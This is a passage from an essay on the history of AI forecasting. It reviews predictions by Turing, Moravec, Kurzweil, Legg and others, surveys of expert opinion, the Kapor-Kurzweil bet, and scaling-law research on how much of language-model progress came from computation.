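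Computers reached the storage Turing had predicted almost exactly on time. A good home computer in 2000 had 128 megabytes of memory, or about a billion binary digits, but nobody had a program that could use them to play the imitation game to his standard. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with five-minute conversations. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to act like a particular kind of person, and Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Turing's standard was only 30%, which is easier to reach than it sounds, since ELIZA, a 1960s program with hand-written replies, managed 23%. His date was about 25 years too early. Llama's parameters take up some 6,500 times the storage he allowed, though this is still well within the range he gave for the brain.

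Turing was most wrong about speed. He thought existing computers were probably fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But billions of nerve cells work at once, while a computer of 1950 did one operation at a time. Meta used about 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train Llama 3.1. At a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of the machines Turing knew, that training would take about a million billion years.

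He expected the hard part to be the programming. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion digits

if they never threw anything away. This comes to 3,000 person-years, not far from the 2,000 that Cyc later consumed. Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and a lot of blank sheets, so that the program for it would be short. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again.

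Turing noticed that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys very little. In his example, a child who had to guess the words of a poem, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take many blows. He therefore wanted another way to teach the machine, such as giving it orders in a symbolic language. Training a network to predict text avoids the same problem, because each word of a book shows which of many thousands of possible words was right. Turing also expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine, which is true of the people who train language models.

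This is close to the learning claim, decades before most of the field accepted it, though Turing was proposing a line of research more than predicting that it would beat other approaches. He left open whether the child machine should start with a complete system of logic built in. He didn't know whether researchers should begin with chess or give a machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them, so he recommended trying both. He admitted he had no very convincing arguments for his forecast.

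### A million PDP-10s

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was a student at Stanford, programming a computer to judge depth from pairs of pictures. The computer was far too slow, and he came to think that the whole field had the same problem. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) measured the shortfall in computing power by comparing human vision with the PDP-10, a typical computer of the large AI laboratories.

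The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points. The part of the brain that processes it is about a thousand times as thick as a layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges. He assumed that it therefore performs a thousand such operations on each picture, and it handles ten pictures a second:

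1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each on a million points

A PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, about a sixteenth of a million. A full picture of a million points would take 160 seconds, so the computer performed 1/160 of an operation a second. Dividing 10,000 by 1/160 gives a gap of 1.6 million. Moravec then divided this by ten, because a program might not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

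He checked the result with a cruder estimate for the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion nerve cells, each either firing or not and able to change once a millisecond, which gives up to 40 trillion bits of change a second. He put the PDP-10 at ten million bits a second at most, so the brain's figure was again millions of times higher.

Moravec thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. The price of an electronic component had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected microprocessors to make it fall a hundredfold in the next five and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976 a million dollars would buy a thousand machines, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. By 1986 the same sum should buy the equivalent of a million.

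The essay compares AI to flight. A designer with a weak engine has to get the wings almost perfect, but "with enough power anything will fly", and the designer can improve the wings afterwards. Moravec thought researchers were wasting their talent looking for clever shortcuts that might not exist, and that faster machines would let them try impractical ideas and see which worked. He blamed this on wishful thinking, snobbery, and a fear that the field would lose its funding if it admitted the problem. He wrote that influential people wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics and disdained any suggestion that the problems were "engineering ones of scale and complexity".

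Moravec didn't say that the machine should learn, although that phrase sounds like the scale claim. He planned to run programs in Lisp and Algol, two ordinary programming languages, on a huge number of linked processors, and he thought writing in such languages was probably the quickest route to a machine equal to a person. One group of processors would analyse a picture while another reasoned about it in Lisp. A reader in 1976 could have accepted every number in the essay and still chosen to build a bigger version of SHRDLU, with hand-written rules.

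### McCarthy's two-day picture

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times the increase Moravec wanted. He thought existing computers could reach that level if programmed well enough, but granted that the shortest path "may well include the million-fold increase".

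Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued that anyone who knew the brute-force solution to vision could demonstrate it on a single picture by the end of the week. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for each of a thousand operations, or 160,000 seconds to process one picture completely. That is less than two days, and Moravec had already used several times as much computer time. A newer model would take about nine hours.

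McCarthy won this exchange, because a program that would work at full speed will also work slowly, and nobody had such a program. But his test only shows that researchers didn't yet have the method. Moravec's better argument was that they needed fast machines to run the many experiments required to find it. The neural network that changed computer vision in 2012 learned from 1.2 million pictures. At 160,000 seconds per picture, one pass through them would have taken about 6,000 years.

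On the whole, McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were inadequate, and Moravec was right that the computers were inadequate too. A PDP-10's memory held about 9.4 million bits. The Toronto network that wrote grammatical nonsense in 2011 had 4.9 million parameters, so it wouldn't have fitted even at two bits per parameter. Someone may yet find a much smaller program that can converse, but nobody has come close to McCarthy's limit.

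### Dates that stopped moving

Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how his forecasts changed. The table combines that account with what he wrote when he made them.

| When he made the forecast | Computation a brain needs | When it would be available |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About a million PDP-10s | About 1986, for $1 million |
| Late 1970s | About 1 trillion operations a second | The late 1990s, if people spent as much as on weapons laboratories |
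| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | About 2030, for $1,000 |

In 2004 he recalled predicting in 1988 that the machine would cost $10,000 by 2020 or 2030, which differs a little from the prices in his book *Mind Children*, shown in the table.

The early dates failed partly because he had assumed someone would pay for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. After 1988 he relied on falling computer prices alone, and his forecast settled at around 2030. In 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but prices had begun to fall faster, and the two changes cancelled out.

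The 1988 hardware forecasts were good, though slightly too cautious. Moravec noted that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. In 2017 a $699 graphics card could do as much, though that price didn't include the rest of the computer.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, also explained why decades of faster computers had done so little for AI. The money available for each project had fallen as quickly as the price of computing. In the mid-1960s researchers used machines that cost $10 million, and by the late 1980s they used $10,000 workstations that were no faster. For thirty years a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions a second, which Moravec considered barely enough to match an insect. After 1990 budgets stopped shrinking, and speed rose a hundredfold in a few years.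 He wrote that "suddenly machines are reading text, recognizing speech" and that robots were driving across the country.

This is Moravec's main evidence about language, and it is weaker than his evidence about vision. Speech recognition did need faster computers, but IBM's group had also changed the method twenty years earlier. In a companion paper of the same period he added translation as an example, yet the commercial translation programs of 1998 mostly relied on hand-built dictionaries and rules. They ran faster than before, but their approach would soon be displaced. Moravec also based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, where scientists knew roughly which operations the cells perform, and no one could make the same comparison for understanding a sentence.

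### The translating telephone

By the late 1990s others were using the same method. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's capacity and projected Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips, forward to find when machines would have enough "raw power" to match it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded a speech recognition company, took the method furthest. In 2001 he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that in 2023.

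Kurzweil also made forecasts about language itself. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer, and that they would commonly use telephones that translated between many pairs of languages as they talked. In 2009 almost everyone still typed. Google released an experimental version of spoken translation, for English and Spanish only, in 2011, and such tools took more than another decade to become good enough for easy conversation. Kurzweil was right that machines would do both jobs but wrong about the date, and dictation still hasn't replaced typing. (He also has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor about a machine passing Turing's test by 2029.)

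In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to score forecasts from the same book independently, and a little over 40% of their verdicts were true or weakly true. A later group scored Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 and judged about half plainly false.

The speech forecast is a useful test of the method because hardware improved as Kurzweil expected. Computing became many times cheaper between 2001 and 2009, but accuracy on conversational speech barely improved, according to the measurements Fortner collected. Accuracy rose again when researchers switched to deep neural networks, which could make use of the cheaper hardware. A forecaster who looked only at the price of computing would have missed both the stall and the later improvement.

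### Learned instead of programmed

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, publicly reviewed his forecasts every year. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) began with a graph of the fastest computers of the previous fifty years. According to *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009), Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. He also expected computers that could do 10^18 operations a second to be commonplace by 2020. This was too optimistic, since the first publicly ranked machine of that speed appeared in 2022.

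Legg gave a better reason than most for linking hardware to intelligence. He argued that with more computing power, researchers can search through more possible programs and can use less efficient ones, so more programs would be good enough. This explains how growth in computing power could affect software progress, but it doesn't give a date, because nobody knows how many programs there are to search or how inefficient a usable one can be.

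On 31 December 2011, Legg left his date unchanged and added a forecast for the next eight years. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI", a rough early version of a general intelligence, with basic vision, hearing, movement control and language. These abilities would be "essentially learnt rather than preprogrammed", and the system would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

He was right about language. GPT-2, which learned its language skills from text, appeared in February 2019, ten months before his deadline. Other programs had learned to see, hear and control movement by then, but no one had combined all these abilities in one system. DeepMind came closer in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could describe pictures, play video games, stack blocks with a robot arm and chat, though it did none of these brilliantly. So the combined system came two or three years late and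 lacked hearing.

This is a much better forecast than Kurzweil's, partly because Legg named abilities and said how the machine would acquire them. He was also well placed to make it, because his own company was trying to build such a system. But he doesn't seem to have foreseen that broad language ability would come from predicting text. When an interviewer asked him in 2011 what would show that human-level AI was near, he suggested a machine that could learn a wide range of games from what it saw and carry its understanding from one to another.

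### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), using an imaginary conversation with Moravec. He argued that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes given that knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but nobody can graph the other two, and a large enough mistake about either makes the predicted date wrong.

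Yudkowsky also compared computation to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would infer that human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless, and he argued that they use computation just as differently. He added that if comparable hardware were enough, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility.

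Moravec's defenders reply that Yudkowsky attacks a weakened version of his forecast. Yudkowsky says Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, but *Mind Children* gives that date only for a ten-million-dollar supercomputer with enough raw speed. The date appears in a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. On this reading, Moravec expected intelligent machines only after ordinary researchers could afford the hardware and had experimented with it for some time.

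Moravec estimated the computation a brain uses while it works, but developers now spend enormous amounts on training. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) includes a question about this difference, drafted by GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train. The Virginia Tech machine, which matched Moravec's 1988 estimate of a brain, would have needed about 300 years to perform them. Even if someone had known in 2004 exactly how to build GPT-3, the hardware that was sufficient by Moravec's method would have been far too slow to train it.

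Moravec's defenders also point out that if computing power doubles every year, misjudging the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand moves the forecast by only ten years. Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec make this point, and replies that Moravec is still arguing about the wrong facts, because people can't learn from biology how much computing power they will need to build AI at any given level of knowledge.

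The dispute was about a newer forecast, made in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She combined several estimates, some based on the brain and one on all the computation in animal evolution. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives her result as a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

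The blogger Scott Alexander returned to the question four years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He wrote that Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computing quite well but badly underestimated how fast researchers would find more efficient methods. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, and the actual rate was nearer 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she predicted that the useful computing power behind the best models would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is the difference between a factor of about 600 and one of about 140,000. With the corrected rates, a later version of her model gives a date of 2030.

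Yudkowsky had therefore correctly identified the source of the error, the growth of knowledge, which he said nobody could graph. He was also right that Cotra's date was too late. But he had expected progress to depend on some new approach that would make her calculation irrelevant, and Alexander judged in February 2026 that none had arrived. Developers had mostly scaled up existing methods, much as she assumed. By 2020 those methods included language models, so she could measure what a given amount of computation achieved. Moravec had no such measurements for language in 1976 or 1988.

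### The case for Moravec

Samuel Albanie, who tests AI models for a living, makes the most enthusiastic case for Moravec in *Reflections on 2025* (2025). He had spent months at Oxford designing ingenious networks for computer vision when, in early 2021, a simpler system beat them because its makers had trained it with far more computation. The result shocked him, and he then found that Moravec had been saying something similar since 1976. He regards Moravec's 1998 remark that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware as one of the most consequential sentences in the field. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" and notes that believing it required thinking that most of the field's leaders were wrong.

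Those who thought a PDP-10 was enough were wrong about hardware, as few people would now dispute, and Moravec deserves credit for saying so when it was unpopular. How much of the later progress came from computation is a separate question. Albanie's experience, though, was with two learning systems, one of which had trained on much more than the other. It supports giving more computation to a program that learns, whereas Moravec, in his 1976 essay, would have used it to run Lisp.

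Moravec also expected machines to learn to see and move first, as animals had, and then to become good at abstract thought by combining those skills with symbolic reasoning. Instead, language models learned to write essays and programs without seeing or moving, while robots lagged behind. This was possible because people had put trillions of words online, a supply of text that Moravec's calculations did not include. In 2007 Google had the text and, by Moravec's 1988 figure, ample computing power to match a human brain, but its translation team used them to count five-word phrases.

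## Surveys of experts and public bets

Moravec and Kurzweil published forecasts because they had a case to argue, but most researchers never published any. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early papers on AI didn't indicate how fast their authors expected progress to be. He thinks the doubters may have had less reason to write. Surveys reach some of the people who didn't publish forecasts. Bets involve very few people, but both sides must agree beforehand on what would prove one of them wrong.

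### Simon and Minsky, in context

The best-known early forecasts are Simon's and Minsky's. Muehlhauser traced them to the original texts, and some are as bold as their reputation. In a 1957 talk, Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved."

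Later accounts exaggerated other forecasts. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do", and people still quote this as a forecast of human-level AI. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in services that involve meeting customers. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This reading may be too generous, because Simon was writing about comparative advantage, and people can keep the jobs at which machines are relatively worst even if machines can do all of them.

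The most extreme forecast is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher the journalist interviewed complained of imaginary quotations, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

I. J. Good, who had published the method for giving unseen events some probability, repeatedly revised his forecast for artificial intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. In 1977 John McCarthy said that AI would take between five and 500 years, and that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan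 Project", with the Einsteins first. His range is too wide to be refuted before 2477, but he did commit himself to the view that ideas mattered more than scale.

The optimists did not persuade everyone. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and John Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?"

Claude Shannon, on the same panel, suspected that translation and pattern recognition would need a new type of computer, one in which no single part had a simple job and "this group of components together performs such and such function". This fairly describes a neural network, though Shannon was thinking of new hardware, and today's networks are programs. He gave no date, but in 1963 he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two. Muehlhauser thinks he would have taken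 Shannon more seriously than Simon or Minsky, because Shannon had a stronger reputation.

### Four rounds of questionnaires

RAND surveyed a group of experts about the future in 1963, two years before it published Dreyfus's critique of AI. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi procedure, in which experts answer questionnaires separately and never meet, so that nobody can sway the others by eloquence or rank. They approached about 150 people, and 82 responded, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. The respondents included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, according to *04 Delphi* (2016).

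Six panels, on subjects such as automation and scientific breakthroughs, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel first suggested breakthroughs, which Gordon and Helmer edited into a list of 49. The members then estimated how likely each breakthrough was in various periods, and from those estimates Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each member gave it an even chance. In later rounds the members saw the group's answers, and anyone who disagreed with the majority could give reasons for the others to consider.

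When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. This convergence does not necessarily mean that the answers became more accurate. The median forecast for the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 in successive rounds. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds and were unsure whether that explained the shift.

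The science panel expected automated translation very soon. Gordon and Helmer listed the breakthroughs by median date, and "automated language translators" fall between new ultra-light building materials (1971) and reliable weather forecasts (1975). The automation panel considered a translator that gets the grammar right, and its place in that panel's list puts the median between 1974 and 1979. Gordon and Helmer included automatic translating machines in their picture of the world of 1984.

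Programs that could translate general text with mostly correct grammar arrived with neural networks in about 2016, some forty years after the median forecast, which was 1974. Gordon and Helmer found that when the median was x years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from about two-thirds of x to five-thirds of x years away. For a median of 1974, that range would be 1971 to 1981, which is also far too early.

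Later reviewers have judged the panels more favorably. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short article for RAND, counts automated translation among the predictions that came true, and *04 Delphi* lists it as on target. Both are right that it happened, but the panels had been asked when it would happen. Only two years after the RAND study, the ALPAC committee, which studied translation specifically, judged its near-term prospects much more accurately.

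Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that many panel members answered questions outside their own field, and that no panel could be expected to foresee an unexpected breakthrough. They also partly accepted the objection that medians count against the "far-out predictor", who may turn out to be right. The medians don't show whether anyone on the panels thought that machines would learn to translate from examples.

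The automation panel also forecast when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test, printed in English and possibly with diagrams, and score above 150. The panel's final median was 1990. Language models that could read both the questions and the diagrams became widely available in 2023. The panel's closest item to a question about method was on mass-produced computers with "motivation by education", which it expected before the IQ machine. This sounds a little like Turing's child machine, but it doesn't specify what the computers would learn or how.

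In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

The 27% were clearly wrong by 1992. The next group's deadline passed in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT wrote better than many adults but could not have done most adults' jobs, so on a strict definition the 42% were right. The answers suggest that Simon and Minsky were not typical, at least by 1972, since nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years. But the survey only tests predictions about the date, because someone who expected hand-written logic to succeed in 2030 would have given the same answer as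 someone who expected a trained network to succeed then.

### What speech researchers expected

Speech researchers provide a better record because they answered questions about the same specific developments over 24 years. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports five surveys of people attending a speech recognition workshop, conducted every six years from 1997. Respondents read a list of statements and gave the year when each would come true, or answered "never". There were 81 respondents in 1997, 105 in 2003, 127 in 2009, 61 in 2015 and only 21 in 2021.

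The 1997 answers were so gloomy that the workshop participants agreed not to publish them, for fear of how funding agencies would react. The answers appeared in 2005, together with those from 2003.

The table gives the median year for five of the statements, with the share of respondents who answered "never" in brackets. The organisers added the last two statements in 2003.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
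|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller can talk to a machine for over ten minutes without realising it isn't human | 2050 (30%) | 2050 (34%) | 2050 (36%) | 2035 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Speech recognition is as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 (9%) | 2030 (19%) | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Most new PCs come with dictation | 2000 (0%) | 2010 (15%) | 2015 (6%) | 2016 (3%) | 2020 (0%) |
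| People create most text by speaking | – | 2100 (47%) | Never (56%) | 2050 (21%) | 2050 (5%) |
| Most speech recognition systems have completely abandoned n-gram models | – | 2100 (47%) | 2045 (35%) | 2030 (9%) | 2030 (0%) |

Respondents put the twelve statements that appeared in every survey an overall median of 13 years away in 1997, 17 in 2003 and 19 in 2009. The increase fits the plateau in accuracy that Fortner wrote about. Respondents who had been in the field longer were neither more nor less optimistic than the others.

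The experts were much too pessimistic about conversation. By 2025 GPT-4.5 could pass for human in five-minute typed conversations. A ten-minute telephone call is harder, but companies were already selling voice agents that answered calls, so the statement had come true or very nearly. The median predictions from 1997, 2003 and 2009 were therefore about 25 years too late, and about a third of respondents had answered "never".

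The respondents were pessimistic about transcription too, and became more so. Microsoft's system matched professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations in 2017. The median prediction in 1997 was 2020, only three years late. The median in 2009 was 2035, which was 18 years late, although respondents then had 12 more years of evidence. In 2021 the median was still nine years away. Presumably the respondents wanted a machine to do as well in a noisy room, or with several people talking at once, as on the standard test.

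The accuracy of a forecast can depend heavily on its wording, as with dictation. Microsoft built dictation into Windows Vista, which came with most new PCs from 2007, so the statement about PCs had arguably already been true for two years when the 2009 respondents predicted it was six years away. Creating most text by speech also requires people to want to dictate. Kurzweil had predicted this for 2009, and the workshop's respondents were right to doubt him. In their 2016 paper of the same title, Moore and Marxer quote one reason a respondent gave, that many people are not skilled at expressing themselves clearly and precisely.

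Respondents who answered "never" could mean that nobody would want a technology, rather than that nobody could build it. The share who thought booking flights by voice over the telephone would never be the norm rose from 5% in 1997 to 41% in 2015, and they pointed out that websites were easier to use. In 2015 a majority also thought the need for speech research would never end, though one respondent said funding agencies seemed to think it had already ended.

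The experts did better than Kurzweil at predicting when telephones would translate between speakers of different languages. He had expected this in the 2000s, while the experts' median forecast in 2003 was 2030. Apple's earphones began translating live conversations in 2025.

The statement about n-gram models is more revealing than any of the dates because it concerns method. In 2003, the year Bengio and colleagues published their neural language model in a journal, 47% of respondents thought speech recognition would never completely abandon n-gram models, and the median date was 2100. The respondents used language models every day. Yet OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, converts sound to text with a single neural network and no n-gram model, and many other systems worked similarly by then.

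Between 2009 and 2015, the share of respondents answering "never" fell from 36% to 5% for conversation and from 35% to 9% for abandoning n-gram models. In 2015 the median respondent expected deep neural networks to replace every major part of a speech system by 2022. Moore and Marxer suggest that the shift in opinion came from Apple's launch of Siri in 2011 and the growing success of deep learning. The experts recognised the new method once it was working on their own tests, but most had given no sign of expecting it before then.

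### Which approaches would contribute

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed a broader group about both dates and methods for their paper "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence". They wrote to the participants of two sets of conferences, to the members of a Greek AI association, and to the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 answered, including 29 of the most-cited authors.

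Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Asking for three dates improved on the 1972 survey by letting people express how unsure they were. It also makes the answers slow to check, because nobody can yet say that 2040 was too early.

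They also asked which research approaches might contribute most, and respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
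| Systems with bodies | 35% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |

An integrated cognitive architecture combines separate parts for memory, planning and other functions, and whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain in software.

By 2013 few respondents expected much from logic, so the field had largely given up on hand-built rules. But the most popular answer was the study of how people think, which contributed rather little to the language models that followed. Those models came from combining neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. Only 36% of respondents chose datasets, so at most 36% chose all three, and the true share may have been much smaller. The list of possible answers did not include training a network to predict text.

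This is weak evidence against the respondents, since they could choose cognitive science without thinking that datasets were useless. But it suggests that the scale claim was a minority view among people who thought about AI for a living, a year after neural networks transformed computer vision.

### Experts and everyone else

Armstrong and Sotala found that the experts' predictions in their collection of AI forecasts looked much like those of the non-experts, who included journalists and other writers. More than a third of all the forecasters predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those that were still open.

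Predicting AI in fifteen to twenty-five years is convenient because the date is close enough to be interesting but far enough away that the forecaster will probably not have to answer for it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

Their result doesn't prove that expertise is worthless. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of the collection and found that 46 came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts worked for an institute that Yudkowsky, one of those futurists, had co-founded. If they had known more people in other fields, such as machine learning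 research, they might have found quite different forecasts.

The collection also contains only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolate from computing power. During those years, Jelinek's group was developing n-gram models and Elman was training his network. Neither predicted a date for human-level AI, so a collection of such dates could not include them.

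### Twenty thousand dollars

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass Turing's test by 2029. Each man put up $10,000, and the winnings go to a charity. Unlike most forecasters, they wrote detailed rules. The candidates are one computer and three people, and each of three judges holds a two-hour typed conversation with every candidate. Each judge then decides which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

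The bet's test is far stricter than Turing's five-minute game, so the 2025 result for GPT-4.5 doesn't decide it. The deadline is in 2029.

Kurzweil argued that computers would soon be powerful enough, that scientists would learn the brain's methods by scanning it, and that a machine could then acquire human knowledge by reading. Kapor mostly disputed the claim about reading. He argued that people learn chiefly from experience and that much of what they know, especially about bodies and emotions, is tacit, so nobody has ever written it down. He thought a machine that had scanned a whole library would still lack this knowledge, and a judge would soon notice.

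Surveys ask for dates, but Kurzweil and Kapor also disagreed about how machines would learn, and Kurzweil has been closer to right so far. Language models did get most of their knowledge from text, though their developers did not have to copy the brain's methods first. Kapor underestimated how much of human experience people had already written down. The models can discuss grief or a stubbed toe convincingly because people have written so much about both. Kapor could still win the bet, because a judge with two hours can ask many more questions about such experiences than one with five minutes.

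## How much of the result came from scale, and where the same reasoning failed

Scale explains part of the success of language models, but better methods also contributed, and researchers disagree about how much. Many people now credit scale, much as Kurzweil expected machines to learn by reading once computers were fast enough. These accounts tend to leave out people who relied on size before 2015 and failed.

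### What a scaling law predicts

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They trained networks of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computation. Loss is the average surprisal per token, measured with natural logarithms instead of halvings, so raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A few months later, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the curve as

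loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a computer doing 10^15 operations a second completes in a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73, or a perplexity of about 5.6. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern extended the curve to a model with a thousand times as much computation and got a loss of 1.24, or a perplexity of about 3.5.

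Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as computation grows. Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times the computation. But a company could now estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

Developers could also improve a model without using more computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been training networks on too little text for their size. The team's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat one with 280 billion that had used about the same computation, because Chinchilla had learned from over four times as much text. The team's formula for a model's loss includes a minimum, which corresponds to Shannon's entropy.

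A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do. Gwern asked in the essay whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and answered "Not that I know of." Measured in the same units, the loss fell by a quarter from GPT-2 to GPT-3, from about 2.3 to 1.73. Gwern calculated that it had halved, but mistakenly compared a figure in bits with one in natural logarithms. The new abilities therefore came with a much smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern thought, which made them even harder to foresee from the curve.

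### Dividing the credit

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, published "Algorithmic progress in language models". They collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Developers increased the computation they used even faster, and Ho and colleagues credited that increase with 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

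This method has to separate the two causes statistically, because developers usually changed their algorithms and the amount of computation together. Hans Gundlach and colleagues used experiments instead in "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025). Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models to see how much each one mattered, and these experiments explained a gain of less than tenfold. Other innovations, whose effects they estimated from published work, multiplied that gain by less than ten, which left more than 99% of the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained.

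Experiments with models of several sizes showed that the transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks grew with the amount of computation used. When the researchers extended this trend to the largest training runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. A developer with a small computer would have gained far less.

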